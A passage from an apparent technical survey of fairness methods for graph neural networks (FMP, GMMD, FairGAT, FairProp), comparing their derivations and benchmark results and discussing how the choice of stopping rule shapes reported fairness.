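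$$\tilde x_v = x_v+\eta\,\phi(x_v),\qquad \phi \text{ minimises } \sum_v\Big\lVert \phi(x_v)-\operatorname*{mean}_{u\in N(v),\,s_u\neq s_v}x_u\Big\rVert^2.$$

Here η sets the strength, and φ is a small network that takes only the node's own attributes, so it can supply an estimate even for a node with no neighbours in the other group.

Adding the cross-group average cancels what differs between groups and keeps what neighbours in both groups share. If an attribute averages +1 in one group and −1 in the other, the true cross-group average for a member of the first group is −1, so adding it with η = 1 brings both groups' averages to zero. Suppose instead that an attribute equals the label, +1 or −1, and is unrelated to s. If 70% of a person's cross-group neighbours share their label, the cross-group average is 0.4 times the person's own value, and adding it strengthens the signal from 1 to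 1.4.

A strength η that is too large reverses the group difference instead of removing it. An η of 1 may be too small, because φ's estimate is much closer to zero than the true cross-group average when a person's attributes are only weakly informative about s. FairSIN needs s in training to find the cross-group neighbours, but φ works without it at prediction. FairSIN's Credit results need the same caution as FairVGNN's, since Ye and colleagues found that FairSIN approved nearly everyone.

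### Message passing as an optimisation problem

The remaining methods place the constraint inside message passing itself. They rest on a way of deriving message passing from an objective. An MLP first turns each node's attributes into a vector, and X collects these vectors. The network then looks for vectors F that are close to X but also similar between neighbours:

$$\min_F\; \frac{\lambda_s}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(F^\top L F)+\frac12\lVert F-X\rVert^2,\qquad L=I-\tilde A.$$

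Ã is the graph's adjacency matrix with each node linked to itself, scaled by the numbers of neighbours. The first term grows when connected nodes have different vectors. The gradient is λ_s LF + F − X, and one gradient step of size γ = 1/(1+λ_s) gives

$$F \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\tilde A F+\gamma X.$$

This update averages over neighbours and mixes in some of the MLP's original output. It is the same as the propagation rule of APPNP, an existing GNN. Adding a fairness term to the objective therefore produces a new message-passing rule, and the network can train with the ordinary classification loss.

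### FMP: a correction after each average

Jiang and colleagues, who derived the condition under which averaging sharpens a group signal, built on this idea to correct the signal as it forms. The finished method is FMP (fair message passing), which Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing Fairness in Graphs*, present with a new set of experiments. FMP adds the term

$$\lambda_f\,\lVert \Delta_s\,\mathrm{softmax}(F)\rVert_1,$$

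where Δ_s takes the average predicted probabilities in one group and subtracts those in the other. Each layer then has five steps:

1. Average over neighbours and mix in X, as above.
2. Correct the result provisionally, using a vector u that has one entry per class and records how strongly to push.
3. Measure the gap in average probabilities after this correction and add a multiple of it to u.
4. Clip each entry of u to between −λ_f and λ_f.
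5. Discard the provisional correction and apply a new one with the updated u.

With two classes, the correction changes the score of a node i in a group of size n_g by an amount of size

$$\frac{\gamma}{n_g}\;p_i(1-p_i)\;|u_1-u_0|,$$

where p_i is the predicted probability. The groups move in opposite directions, and people near p = 0.5 move most.

| Model | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP |
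|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70.5 | 1.6 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| GCN | 71.8 | 3.3 | 73.1 | 3.5 |
| APPNP | 66.9 | 3.9 | 69.8 | 2.0 |
| FMP | 70.5 | 0.8 | 72.2 | 0.7 |

These are good results, but the correction as printed looks too small to explain them. The smaller region in Pokec-z has about 24,000 users. The largest λ_f that Jiang and colleagues list in their main search is 100, so |u₁ − u₀| is at most 200. Since p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, a layer changes a user's score by at most 0.25 × 200 / 24,000, or about 0.002. That shift can change the prediction only for users whose scores are almost exactly at the threshold.

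Unless the code scales the correction differently, much of the improvement probably comes from tuning λ_s, the weight on smoothness. At λ_s = 0 the network is a plain MLP, and FMP's accuracy is within 0.3 points of the MLP's on both Pokec graphs. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy and ΔSP are extremely sensitive to λ_s. *FairProp* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) also supports this explanation. It reports that FMP's ΔSP on Credit was 3.5 points, the same as that of APPNP, which has no fairness term. Running FMP once with λ_f set to zero would show how much the fairness term adds.

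### GMMD: pulling the groups together

GMMD, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, replaces FMP's fairness term with the maximum mean discrepancy, the measure of difference between groups that FairGLite uses as a training loss. One gradient step on the new objective adds the following to the ordinary update of node i:

$$4\gamma\lambda_f\alpha\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\,(F_j-F_i),\qquad P_{ij}=\begin{cases}\;\;\,k_{ij}/(N_0N_1) & s_i\neq s_j\\ -k_{ij}/N_t^2 & s_i=s_j=t\end{cases}$$

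N₀ and N₁ are the group sizes, and k_ij = exp(−α‖F_i − F_j‖²) is near 1 for similar nodes and near 0 for distant ones. Every node moves towards members of the other group and away from members of its own, whether or not an edge connects them. Zhu and colleagues found that cross-group pairs with the same label are more similar than pairs with different labels, which helps to explain why this movement doesn't erase label information. But if the groups start far apart, k_ij is almost zero for every cross-group pair and the correction vanishes, so α needs tuning to the scale of the vectors.

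A simpler variant, GMMD-S, keeps only the attraction between groups. Its printed formula gives cross-group pairs a negative weight, which would push the groups apart. Deriving the gradient gives a positive weight, as in GMMD, and implementations should use the positive weight.

The clearest result is on Bail with a GCN encoder, where GMMD-S cut ΔSP from 7.4 to 1.7 points and raised accuracy from 84.6% to 85.6%. GMMD reached 2.8 points at 85.0% accuracy. On Credit, GMMD cut ΔSP from 12.9 to 1.6 points, but a classifier that approves everyone would match its accuracy of 78.1% and F1 of 87.6%. Its AUROC was still 0.72, so the model ranks people usefully, and a different threshold might recover some of the lost decisions.

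An ablation on the German dataset suggests that most of the reduction in ΔSP came from changing the architecture. ΔSP was 35.2 points for a plain GCN, 2.1 for the full method, and 6.1 for the method without its fairness term. Removing both the fairness term and smoothing, which leaves little more than an MLP, gave 2.9, and the difference from the full method was within the variation between runs.

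### Kose and Shen's FairGAT: fixing the share of attention

In an ordinary GAT, the attention weights a node gives its neighbours sum to 1 and can be split among them in any way. Kose and Shen's FairGAT instead gives a fixed share α of the total weight to neighbours from the other group and the rest to neighbours from the same group. Attention still determines how the weight is divided within each group.

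The right α follows from the group averages. Let c₁ and c₀ be the two groups' average vectors before aggregation, and let R₁ and R₀ be the proportions of each group that have at least one neighbour in the other. A member of group 1 with such a neighbour ends up, on average, with (1 − α)c₁ + αc₀, and a member without one stays at c₁. The average of group 1 is therefore c₁ − αR₁(c₁ − c₀), and the average of group 0 is c₀ + αR₀(c₁ − c₀). Subtracting them gives

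$$(c_1-c_0)\,\big[1-\alpha(R_1+R_0)\big],$$

which is zero at α = 1/(R₁ + R₀). If everybody has a cross-group neighbour, half of all attention should cross the group boundary. In Pokec-z, a typical user has 18 neighbours, of whom only about one lives in the other region. That one friend would count as much as the other 17 together. If only 60% of each group had such a friend, α would be 0.83. A cap on α limits the damage to accuracy.

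Kose and Shen derive two further steps from their upper bound on the disparity. They divide every weight matrix by its spectral norm to limit amplification, and they shrink the representations by a constant factor. Read literally, their attention formula gives people without cross-group neighbours a total weight of only 1 − α, so implementers have to decide whether to restore it to 1.

On Pokec-n, Kose and Shen's FairGAT lowered ΔSP from the plain GAT's 2.3 points to 0.7, with accuracy unchanged at about 68%. On Pokec-z, it lowered ΔSP from 3.6 to 2.6 and ΔEO from 4.3 to 1.6. The plain GAT's ΔSP had a standard deviation above 2.5 points on both graphs, so the evidence of lower ΔSP is weak, but FairGAT varied much less between runs. On Recidivism, ΔSP fell only from 8.1 to 7.4. The derivation predicts a small change on this graph because its edges are almost unrelated to race and an ordinary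 GAT already gives about half its attention to the other group.

### FairProp: projecting onto equal averages

FMP and GMMD add a penalty for unfairness and take a step against it. Kariotakis and Konar's FairProp, from October 2026, imposes a constraint that the network cannot violate. It minimises the same smoothness objective as APPNP, but only over representations whose group averages are equal. After each round of propagation, the network projects the result onto this set, meaning that it moves to the nearest point that satisfies the constraint. For a node v in group g, the projection is

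$$h_v \leftarrow h_v+\bar h-\bar h_g,$$

where h̄ is the average over all nodes and h̄_g the average over the group. Each group shifts as a block until the averages coincide. The operation has no parameters, and the gradient passes through it in the same form, so the MLP underneath trains with the ordinary classification loss.

Kariotakis and Konar test this exact version against APPNP over 20 runs:

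| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | APPNP accuracy | APPNP ΔSP | FairProp accuracy | FairProp ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Age | 80.9 | 3.5 | 80.8 | 0.4 |
| Recidivism | Race | 67.1 | 18.4 | 66.8 | 3.5 |
| Pokec-z | Gender | 67.6 | 5.2 | 67.2 | 0.7 |
| Pokec-n | Gender | 67.7 | 6.6 | 67.3 | 0.2 |

The largest loss of accuracy is 0.4 points. Accuracy on Credit is well above the 78% that a classifier would get by approving everyone. The Pokec rows use gender instead of region, and the Recidivism graph has 6,172 defendants instead of the usual 18,876, so these figures aren't comparable with those from other papers.

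Projecting only once, after the last round, would also equalise the averages, but it would move everyone in a group by the same amount, and the smaller group would move further. On Credit, card holders aged 25 or under make up 9% of the data and would account for 91% of the shift. Projecting in every round lets the corrections spread along the edges, so people with many cross-group neighbours move less than people deep inside their own group.

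A relaxed version allows the averages to differ by up to a set tolerance. Kariotakis and Konar found that accuracy barely changed as they loosened the constraint. The main exception was predicting credit scores on the German dataset, where exact equality raised the average error from 0.40 to 0.48 and a looser constraint lowered it to 0.45.

### The dispute over FMP's convergence

Jiang and colleagues describe the five steps of FMP as an algorithm with a convergence guarantee. Kariotakis and Konar object that the guarantee requires a convex problem, and that FMP's problem is not convex because its fairness term applies a softmax before comparing the groups.

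The objection is correct, and a two-person example shows that the gap in probabilities is not convex in the scores. Suppose one person's score is 0, which gives a probability of 0.5, and the other's is a. The gap is then |σ(a) − 0.5|, which is 0 at a = 0 and 0.48 at a = 4. A convex function would be at most 0.24 halfway between them, but the gap at a = 2 is 0.38. Without convexity, the steps can converge to a solution that isn't the best one, or fail to converge.

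FairProp constrains the vectors before the softmax, which keeps the problem convex. Kariotakis and Konar prove that each round multiplies the distance to the unique optimum by no more than a fixed factor below 1. In the version without extra penalties, that factor is at most 1 − γ, so with their usual γ of 0.1 and ten rounds, the remaining distance is at most 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the original. The network may therefore stop some way from the optimum, although the averages are exactly equal after every round. The proof takes the MLP's weights as given, so it doesn't cover training.

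FMP uses only two layers in its experiments, so neither method iterates to convergence. FairProp's practical advantage is that its constraint holds for any number of rounds.

### Equal averages are still not equal decisions

Like FairGNN's linear adversary, FairProp equalises only averages, so it can miss other differences between groups. In the earlier example, where one group's scores split into a low half and a high half, the projection shifts the groups by a few hundredths and leaves ΔSP at 50 points.

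Kariotakis and Konar's bound limits the gap in average predicted probability to the difference between the groups' average scores plus a term for the spread of scores within each group. Projection removes only the difference. With two classes whose scores each have a standard deviation of 1, the remaining term allows a gap of 100 percentage points, the largest possible, so the bound restricts nothing. When they also penalised the spread in link prediction (predicting which nodes share an edge), the gap reached zero only after accuracy had collapsed. When the model predicts a number directly, with no sigmoid or softmax, the spread term drops out and the guarantee becomes exact. FairProp's gap between average predictions was zero on all three regression datasets.

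The other theoretical guarantees are weaker. GMMD's bound multiplies the largest deviation of any node's attributes by a constant greater than 10. Kose and Shen's bound contains a term that grows with the square root of the number of nodes, which is about 260 on Pokec-z. Both bounds show which quantities to reduce but give no useful limit on ΔSP.

### When the model needs s to make a prediction

FMP, GMMD, Kose and Shen's FairGAT and FairProp all use the sensitive attribute s in the forward pass to compute predictions. FMP and FairProp need it to decide which way to shift each person, GMMD to decide whom to pull towards whom, and FairGAT to divide attention among neighbours. Jiang and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of FMP.

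A lender using any of these methods would need s for every new applicant and for everyone already in the graph. In Dai and Wang's setting, where s is known for very few people, an estimator would have to fill in the rest, and its mistakes would directly change individual scores. People could also improve their scores by declaring the other group. If the lender dropped the correction after training, the gap would probably return, because FairProp's projection removes the difference between groups before the loss is computed, so the MLP is never penalized for separating them.

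Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, have average scores of 0.6 and 0.2 before FairProp's projection, and a lender approves applicants who score above zero. The projection lowers every score in A by 0.2 and raises every score in B by 0.2. Two applicants with identical records and a raw score of 0.1 end at −0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, so the lender refuses the first and approves the second. FairProp relies on this dependence on s, which NIFTY trains a model to avoid.

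It may be unlawful for a model's scores to depend on a sensitive attribute. In the United States, a lender that scores applicants partly by race or sex risks a claim of disparate treatment under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, even when its aim is to narrow a gap. Regulation B, which implements the Act, also restricts lenders from asking about most of the characteristics the Act covers. For hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A group-specific shift in a hiring score comes very close to such an adjustment. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation allows the processing of data on ethnicity, religion or health only on specific grounds.

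Methods that use s only in training don't give different scores to two people who differ only in s, though the organisation still needs a lawful way to collect s for the training data. Jiang and colleagues see an advantage in using s explicitly, because an auditor can compare the scores before and after the correction without retraining. This is useful where the law permits the correction, for example when s is an attribute such as region, which many laws don't protect.

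### Stability, cost and what to check

| Method | Where the constraint sits | s in training | s at prediction | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | Loss on representations and scores | Some nodes, the rest estimated | No | Unstable training, leakage that a fresh probe finds |
| FairVGNN | Mask on input attributes, plus an adversary | Yes | No | Approving nearly everyone, running out of memory |
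| NIFTY | Agreement between the graph and its flipped copy | Yes | Yes, as an input | Proxies for s keep ΔSP high |
| FairSIN | Vector added to the attributes | Yes | No | Over-correction, approving nearly everyone |
| FMP | Correction after each average | Yes | Yes | A correction too small to matter |
| GMMD | Attraction between groups in each layer | Yes | Yes | No pull when groups are far apart, cost of comparing all pairs |
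| Kose and Shen's FairGAT | Share of attention across groups | Yes | Yes | A few cross-group neighbours dominate |
| FairProp | Projection after each average | Yes | Yes | Equal averages but unequal decisions |

The four methods that build the constraint into message passing train no second network, which removes the main cause of FairGNN's instability. FairProp's ΔSP had a standard deviation of between 0.2 and 0.4 points across 20 runs. In the same experiments, FairGNN's ΔSP on Pokec-z had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and its accuracy was 53.9%, compared with the 70% that Dai and Wang reported with region as the sensitive attribute. Kariotakis and Konar used published settings for each method where they existed, so FairGNN's results are partly a sign that its settings don't carry over to a new attribute. Removing the adversary doesn't guarantee stability. GMMD's ΔSP on Bail was 2.8,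 with a standard deviation of 2.0.

Most of these constraints also add little computation. On Pokec-z, Kose and Shen measured 0.30 seconds per training epoch for a plain GAT, 0.31 for their FairGAT, 0.68 for FairGNN and 1.28 for NIFTY, which has to process two copies of the graph. FairProp and FMP add work proportional to the number of nodes, which is less than the work of averaging over the edges. GMMD is the exception among the message-passing methods because it compares every pair of nodes. Pokec-z has 4.6 billion pairs, and a single matrix of that size would take about 18 gigabytes. Zhu and colleagues therefore update only a random sample from each group, and the largest graph they tested was Credit, with 30,000 nodes. When Kariotakis and Konar ran FairVGNN on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, it either ran out of memory or took too long on both Pokec graphs.

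FairProp has the strongest case when the sensitive attribute s can legally be used and is available at prediction time, because its constraint holds exactly and needs no balancing. Otherwise, the options are FairGNN, FairVGNN and FairSIN. For FairVGNN and FairSIN, the false positive rate is the first number to check.

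## Choosing when to stop training and which model to keep

Training produces a different model at every epoch, and one of them must be chosen. The command that Dai and Wang publish for FairGNN on Pokec-z runs for 2,000 epochs. Training an ordinary classifier can stop when its loss no longer improves on the validation nodes, which are set aside for such decisions. A fair model is judged on both accuracy and fairness, which may be best at different epochs. Each setting of the fairness penalty weights also produces another 2,000 candidates.

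### Fairness keeps moving after accuracy settles

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023), Ganesh, Chang and colleagues trained small networks on census and image data without a fairness constraint. At every epoch they measured average odds, the average of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates. Accuracy settled before epoch 100, but average odds kept changing, often a lot from one epoch to the next.

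Average odds varied mainly because of the order in which the network saw the training data. When 50 runs started from different weights but used the same order, their average odds rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the runs shared their starting weights but not the order, the correlation was 0.04. Predictions changed most often in the smallest group, women with high incomes.

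FairGNN processes the whole graph at every step, so it has no data order to shuffle. Its fairness gaps probably fluctuate during training because the encoder and adversary keep adjusting to each other and because dropout randomly switches off parts of the network.

Ganesh and colleagues also found that the best fairness score among the saved models kept improving as they saved more of them. Picking the epoch with the smallest gap out of 2,000 therefore gives a small gap partly by luck, and the model's real gap can be estimated only on nodes not used to choose the epoch.

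### Selecting for fairness needs s on validation nodes

Choosing the fairest epoch requires the true sensitive attribute of the validation nodes. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) reports that 6,728 users in the full Pokec-z graph have both a region, which is the sensitive attribute, and a label. Dai and Wang's validation set is a quarter of these users, or about 1,700. FairGNN needs all of their regions to choose its epoch, more than eight times the 200 it trains with.

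Even 1,700 users give only a rough estimate of ΔSP and ΔEO. If half of each group receives a positive prediction, the 95% confidence interval for ΔSP extends about 5 points either way. For ΔEO, which uses only the roughly 490 users with positive labels, it extends about 9. Comparisons between epochs are more precise because every epoch is tested on the same users, so some of the error cancels.

The estimator's predictions ŝ could replace the missing sensitive attributes. Under the independence condition of Dai and Wang's theorem, ΔSP computed from ŝ is proportional to the true ΔSP, so if the estimator stays fixed, the epoch with the smallest estimated gap also has the smallest true gap. If independence fails, the search may select an epoch where the estimator's errors make the gap look smaller than it is.

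GradDist, a measure that Zhu and colleagues propose alongside Grad2Fair, needs no sensitive attributes. It draws a smooth curve of the gradients of the misclassified nodes, finds the two highest peaks, and divides the distance between them by the full range of the gradients, on the assumption that each peak belongs to one group. Across three families of synthetic graphs, GradDist correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 with the setting that controlled the bias. Those tests compared different graphs rather than epochs of one model. On Pokec-z, the two groups' gradients overlap completely.

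Methods that train without s face the same problem. Grad2Fair's grid search covers at least 1,040 combinations of settings for each dataset and backbone, and choosing the fairest of them requires s.

### Three rules in use

Qian and colleagues found three model selection rules in the code of fair GNNs:

- **Threshold rule:** discard every epoch whose validation accuracy or AUC is below a preset value, then keep the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. FairGNN's code does this.
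- **Loss rule:** keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss. NIFTY's code does this.
- **AUC rule:** keep the epoch with the highest validation AUC.

The thresholds need resetting for each dataset. For Pokec-z, FairGNN's published command sets them at 69% accuracy and an AUC of 0.76. The accuracy threshold is about one percentage point below what Dai and Wang's plain GCN achieved, so setting it well requires training one first.

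The other two rules need no sensitive attributes, but they ignore fairness. This matters more when the same rule also sets the penalty weights. Dong and colleagues choose hyperparameters by the lowest validation loss. If this is the classification loss, the search will tend to pick the weakest fairness penalty in the grid, because penalties usually reduce accuracy. If it is the method's full objective, losses aren't comparable across penalty weights, because changing a weight changes the scale of the loss.

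Qian and colleagues applied all three rules to NIFTY with a GCN on German:

| Rule | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 69.2 | 62.0 | 81.4 | 2.58 | 0.63 |
| Loss | 69.2 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 8.16 | 4.62 |
| AUC | 61.6 | 64.3 | 68.6 | 5.55 | 1.02 |

The threshold and loss rules gave the same accuracy, but ΔSP was three times as large under the loss rule. The threshold rule's model is close to one that classifies every client as a good risk, which would have 70% accuracy and an F1 of 82.4%.

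Qian and colleagues also noticed that, in the paper that introduced NIFTY, Agarwal and colleagues used the loss rule for NIFTY and the AUC rule for FairGNN. That comparison therefore left out the fairness-based selection in FairGNN's own code, and any difference between the two methods in that paper is partly due to the different rules.

### The adaptive rule

Qian and colleagues propose replacing the preset thresholds with ones that depend on the model's own best scores:

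1. Find the highest validation accuracy, AUC and F1 that the run reached at any epoch.
2. Multiply each by 0.95 to get three thresholds.
3. Among the epochs that meet all three, find the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO, and keep it if that sum is smaller than the best so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90.

As printed, the loop tries every ratio, even after it finds an epoch that qualifies. Every epoch that passes at 0.95 also passes at 0.90, so the final choice is the fairest epoch that passes at 0.90, and the stricter ratios only break ties. If the aim is to loosen the thresholds only when no epoch qualifies, the loop should stop at the first ratio that yields one.

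The five epochs below are invented to show how the rules differ. Accuracy and F1 are in percent, the gaps are in percentage points, and all figures are for validation nodes.

| Epoch | Accuracy | AUC | F1 | Loss | ΔSP | ΔEO | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70.4 | 0.772 | 69.0 | 0.571 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 17.0 |
| 400 | 70.0 | 0.776 | 69.5 | 0.580 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 |
| 600 | 69.3 | 0.763 | 68.0 | 0.590 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
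| 800 | 67.6 | 0.742 | 66.5 | 0.605 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 64.0 | 0.712 | 63.0 | 0.640 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The loss rule keeps epoch 200 and the AUC rule keeps epoch 400. With FairGNN's thresholds of 69% for accuracy and 0.76 for AUC, the threshold rule keeps epoch 600. For the adaptive rule, a ratio of 0.95 gives thresholds of 66.9% for accuracy, 0.737 for AUC and 66.0% for F1. Epochs 200 to 800 pass, and epoch 800 has the smallest gaps among them. Epoch 1,000 fails on accuracy until the ratio falls to 0.90, which lowers the accuracy threshold to 63.4%, and it then replaces epoch 800. The printed algorithm therefore keeps epoch 1,000, while a version that stops at the first successful ratio keeps epoch 800.

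Real results vary less neatly. In an appendix, Qian and colleagues compare the rules on six datasets, using FairGNN for the first three and NIFTY for the others. Each entry gives the test ΔSP, with accuracy in parentheses:

| Dataset | Threshold | Loss | AUC | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 1.2 (66.8) | 1.0 (68.6) | 1.3 (68.7) | 0.8 (68.2) |
| Pokec-n | 8.1 (68.9) | 8.1 (68.4) | 9.0 (68.3) | 8.1 (68.9) |
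| NBA | 1.8 (69.0) | 7.0 (69.0) | 0.0 (47.9) | 1.4 (70.9) |
| German | 1.7 (70.0) | 1.1 (71.2) | 6.9 (65.6) | 1.5 (72.0) |
| Bail | 4.9 (81.1) | 4.8 (80.1) | 2.1 (70.3) | 4.9 (81.7) |
| Credit | 10.1 (68.5) | 8.8 (74.2) | 13.3 (60.4) | 8.7 (74.7) |

On NBA, the AUC rule kept a model with an F1 of zero, so it correctly identified no player with an above-median salary. Its AUC of 0.80 was still the highest, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. On German, the loss rule gave a ΔSP of 1.1, compared with 8.2 in the earlier experiment, so the ranking of the rules on this dataset is unstable. The accuracies on German are all multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests a test set of 250 clients. About 78 of them would be women, so one changed prediction for a woman would move ΔSP by 1.3 points.

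### How the adaptive rule can reward a useless model

Under the adaptive rule, an epoch with no fairness gap can never be replaced, because a replacement needs a strictly smaller sum of gaps. A classifier that approves everyone has no gap, and on Credit its accuracy and F1 are comparable to those of published fair GNNs. Its AUC can also be high if its scores rank people well, so it can pass all three thresholds.

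This almost certainly happened in Qian and colleagues' own results for the plain MLP on Credit. Over five runs, its ΔSP averaged 2.26 with a standard deviation of 4.51, and its ΔEO averaged 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.56. Both standard deviations are about twice the average. If they were calculated by dividing by five, that is the maximum for five non-negative numbers, and it occurs only when four of them are zero.

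The accuracy figures fit the same explanation. Four runs at 77.88%, exactly the share of positive labels in the dataset, and one at 73.03% would give the reported average of 76.91% and standard deviation of 1.94. The one run that did not approve everyone would have a ΔSP of 11.3, close to the GCN's average of 11.5, so the MLP's apparent advantage over the GCN on this dataset comes from the four runs that approved everyone.

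A fourth threshold, on balanced accuracy, would prevent this. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates, which is 50% for any classifier that gives everyone the same prediction.

### How much the rule matters

Sasaki's benchmark measures how much of the variation in results comes from the stopping rule. It combines eight methods, including an untreated GNN, with four backbones and three stopping rules, and runs them on nine graphs. Three of the graphs are new and consist of people and their relationships in the knowledge graphs YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. On these three, the models predict occupation, and the sensitive attribute is nationality or, for Wikidata, gender.

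Two of the stopping rules maximise validation accuracy and F1. The third, called Mixed, maximises

$$\mathrm{ACC}+\mathrm{F1}-\tfrac12(\Delta_{SP}+\Delta_{EO}).$$

This means a one-point gain in accuracy always offsets a two-point rise in ΔSP. In the invented example, Mixed would keep the model from epoch 600.

Sasaki then uses Shapley values to divide the variation in each measure among the three choices. Each choice's share is the extra variation it explains when added, averaged over every order of adding the three.

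| Graphs | Measure | Method | Backbone | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graphs | ΔSP | 48.5% | 4.0% | 47.4% |
| | ΔEO | 48.3% | 2.3% | 49.5% |
| | Accuracy | 46.6% | 9.3% | 44.2% |
| Social (Pokec) | ΔSP | 84.4% | 0.9% | 14.7% |
| | ΔEO | 69.1% | 1.1% | 29.7% |
| | Accuracy | 78.0% | 14.6% | 7.4% |
| Similarity (Bail, Credit) | ΔSP | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| | ΔEO | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
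| | Accuracy | 53.9% | 43.7% | 2.4% |

On knowledge graphs, the stopping rule explains almost as much of the variation in ΔSP as the choice of fairness method. On Bail and Credit, the rule barely affects accuracy but strongly affects both fairness gaps, so two papers that use different rules could report similar accuracy for the same method but different fairness. The rule matters least on the Pokec graphs. Sasaki suggests that this is because researchers so often develop and test their methods on these graphs.

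The shares in each row add up to about 100%, so they describe only the variation that the three choices explain together. They don't show how much comes from the random seed or the data split. Two of Sasaki's three rules ignore fairness, and comparing a different set of rules could give different shares.

### Reporting the whole frontier

None of the five invented epochs is better than another on both accuracy and ΔSP, so they form a Pareto frontier, a set of options where switching to one that is better on one measure means doing worse on the other. Each rule picks a different epoch.

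Comparing two methods at a single point each can reverse their ranking. Suppose method X produces the five invented epochs, and method Y reaches a ΔSP of 4.0 at 70.2% accuracy, 2.0 at 69.5% and 1.2 at 67.8%. At any accuracy between 68% and 70%, Y has the smaller gap. But if the loss rule keeps Y's most accurate model and the adaptive rule keeps X's epoch 800, X looks fairer, with a gap of 1.5 against Y's 4.0. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) attributes some of the worst results among its baselines to the training procedure, and suggests that those methods can move only a limited distance along the frontier.

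A report can show the frontier in five steps:

1. Train each method with several penalty weights and at least five seeds, and record validation accuracy, balanced accuracy and both gaps at every epoch.
2. Choose several accuracy floors in advance, such as 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 points below the plain GNN.
3. For each seed and floor, keep the setting and epoch with the smallest validation gap among those that meet the floor and have acceptable balanced accuracy.
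4. Measure the chosen models once on the test nodes, and plot every seed as well as the average and standard deviation for each floor.
5. Add the plain GNN, the MLP and the classifier that gives everyone the most common label to the same plot.

Drawing the frontier through the best test results instead would favour lucky runs. The plot should also use few measures, because using many can leave too many combinations to choose from. Sasaki counts the combinations that no other combination beats on all five of accuracy, AUC, F1, ΔSP and ΔEO. On DBpedia, 42 of at most 72 qualified, which is more than half.

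Plotting every seed would have exposed the four collapsed MLP runs on Credit immediately. Reporting the sign of the gap also helps. If five seeds give gaps of +3, −3, +2, −2 and 0 points, the average ΔSP is 2 even though the model favours neither group consistently. The figure after a ± sign needs a label, because Sasaki reports variances while most papers on fair GNNs report standard deviations.

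Training many seeds takes a lot of compute, so Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the spread across seeds from a single run. In their experiments, the distribution of average odds over epochs 100 to 300 of one run closely matched the distribution over 200 separate runs. Most of that variation came from the shuffled data order, so the method may not work for a GNN trained on the whole graph at every step, which has no data order to shuffle. Comparing the spread over late epochs with the spread over five seeds would test the method on a given dataset.

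## What benchmarks show about fairness and accuracy

Most published results for a fair GNN come from the people who designed it, who also chose the baselines, the tuning effort and the stopping rule. Three benchmark studies instead put several methods through one procedure:

| | Dong and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | Sasaki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair methods | 10 | 2 (FairGNN and NIFTY) | 7 |
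| Graphs | 7, including two new co-authorship networks | The 6 standard graphs and 7 new ones | 9, including 3 knowledge graphs |
| Untreated baselines | GNN, DeepWalk | GCN, MLP | GNN |
| Backbones | GCN | GCN | GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE, H2GCN |
| Runs | 3 | 5 | 5, each with a new data split |
| Model selection | Lowest validation loss | Adaptive rule | Accuracy, F1 and Mixed, reported separately |

H2GCN is a GNN for graphs in which neighbours often differ. It keeps a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors.

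Only the third benchmark is fully independent of the methods it tests. Suhang Wang, who designed FairGNN with Enyan Dai, is also an author of Qian and colleagues' study, although its results are often unfavorable to FairGNN. Yushun Dong helped design four of the ten methods in his benchmark (EDITS, FairVGNN, REDRESS and GUIDE), and its guide for practitioners recommends three of them.

Dong and colleagues found that FairGNN reduced ΔSP on all six graphs where it ran. The reduction was largest on Credit, from 20.6 to 2.5 points, and smallest on Recidivism, from 8.5 to 7.5. But FairGNN's AUC on Credit was only 0.57, and its accuracy there had a standard deviation of 14 points over three runs. Two methods that ignore node attributes, FairWalk and CrossWalk, had the lowest ΔSP on five of the seven graphs. Both adapt DeepWalk so that its random walks cross between groups more often. They usually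 predicted the labels less well than the GNNs.

The same study concludes that fairness need not reduce accuracy, partly because several fair methods predicted better than the plain GNN. But that GNN was a weak baseline, with an AUC of 0.64 on Pokec-z, where Qian and colleagues got 0.75 from a GCN and 0.71 from an MLP. On the other four graphs in both studies, its AUC was 4 to 8 points lower. Comparing a fair method with a poorly tuned baseline can easily hide a loss of accuracy.

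### FairGNN on Pokec-z, measured five times

FairGNN's best-known result is its ΔSP of 0.9 points on Pokec-z. Later studies repeated that experiment under their own conditions:

| Source | Users in the graph | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, FairGNN | ΔSP, GCN | ΔSP, FairGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Wang | 67,797 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 9.9 | 0.9 |
| Dong and colleagues | 67,796 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
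| Qian and colleagues | 67,797 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Sasaki, smaller version | 7,659 | 68.6 | 68.1 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Sasaki, larger version | 67,796 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

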